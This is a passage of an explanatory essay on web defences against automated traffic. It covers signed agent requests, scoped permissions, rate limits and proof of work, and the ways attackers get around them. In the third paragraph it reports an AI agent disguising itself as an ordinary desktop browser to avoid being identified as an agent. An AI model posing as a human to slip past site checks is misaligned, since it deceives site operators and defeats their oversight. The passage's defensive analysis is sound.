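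*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a case where signed requests would have helped. In one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent. All of them went to the sign-in page, where attackers were trying stolen passwords. That was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits that Cequence, the security company behind the data, counted across five industries that week. If the real agent signed its requests, the marketplace could have rejected every unsigned visit under the agent's name without analyzing behavior.

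A signature identifies the operator but not what is acting on the operator's behalf. Xu and Li (2026) note in *Proof-of-Agentness* that a simple script could use an authenticated agent identity just as a language model could. A valid signature also doesn't show that the agent's user has good intentions or owns the account the agent is using.

Disguised agents are unaffected because they can omit the signature and pose as people. Pogorelec describes one that visited a telecom company's site as an ordinary desktop browser, and its traffic grew to between 19,000 and 32,000 requests a day. The company noticed it after a browser update. Customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but the agent's traffic switched almost completely within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated all the browsers at once. No single visit would have revealed that pattern, whatever its cursor movements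 looked like. The agent reviewed bills and added devices to shopping carts, and the company let it continue under monitoring because its activity was not malicious.

### Limits on what any visitor can do

A site can also restrict harmful actions without deciding who is human. It can cap the number of tickets per account, slow down repeated login attempts, or require extra verification before a payment. These limits apply equally to people, crude scripts and bots that imitate human mouse movement perfectly.

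Cequence recommends saving the extra checks for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account. In its sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products, so most of the agents would not have faced one. Its advice rests partly on sales material, including a claim that 82% of the traffic in one wave of unauthorized logins scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. But the reasoning doesn't depend on that number, because a visitor who goes only to the sign-in page and fails every time is probably attacking the site, whatever their mouse movements look like.

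Xu and Li propose limiting each permission to a particular client and set of actions, with an expiry time and a cap on its use. For example, a shop could let an assistant make one purchase within the next ten minutes, so anyone who stole that permission could do little with it.

Another kind of limit is proof of work, which requires the visitor's computer to solve a calculation before the page opens. When Fayolle and colleagues tested one such system, it stopped simple scrapers that couldn't run scripts, but every automated browser and every AI agent got through. Proof of work also costs an attacker little. If a visit takes one second of computing and an hour of computing costs five cents, a million visits cost about $14.

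Lee and Elmore describe two further measures that Cloudflare planned to introduce late in the year. One is a queue that would slow legitimate agents down without turning them away. The other would randomly block, challenge or admit suspected bots, so that attackers learn less from each attempt. It would treat people wrongly suspected of being bots the same way.

Attackers with many accounts can get around per-account limits, including limits on queries to a detector. A site can make new accounts harder to open, for instance by requiring a payment card, but that also excludes some real customers. Limits on volume do even less against an attacker who needs to act only once, such as a thief emptying a stolen account. Extra verification at payment is more useful in that case, unless the thief also controls the victim's phone or persuades the victim to approve the payment.
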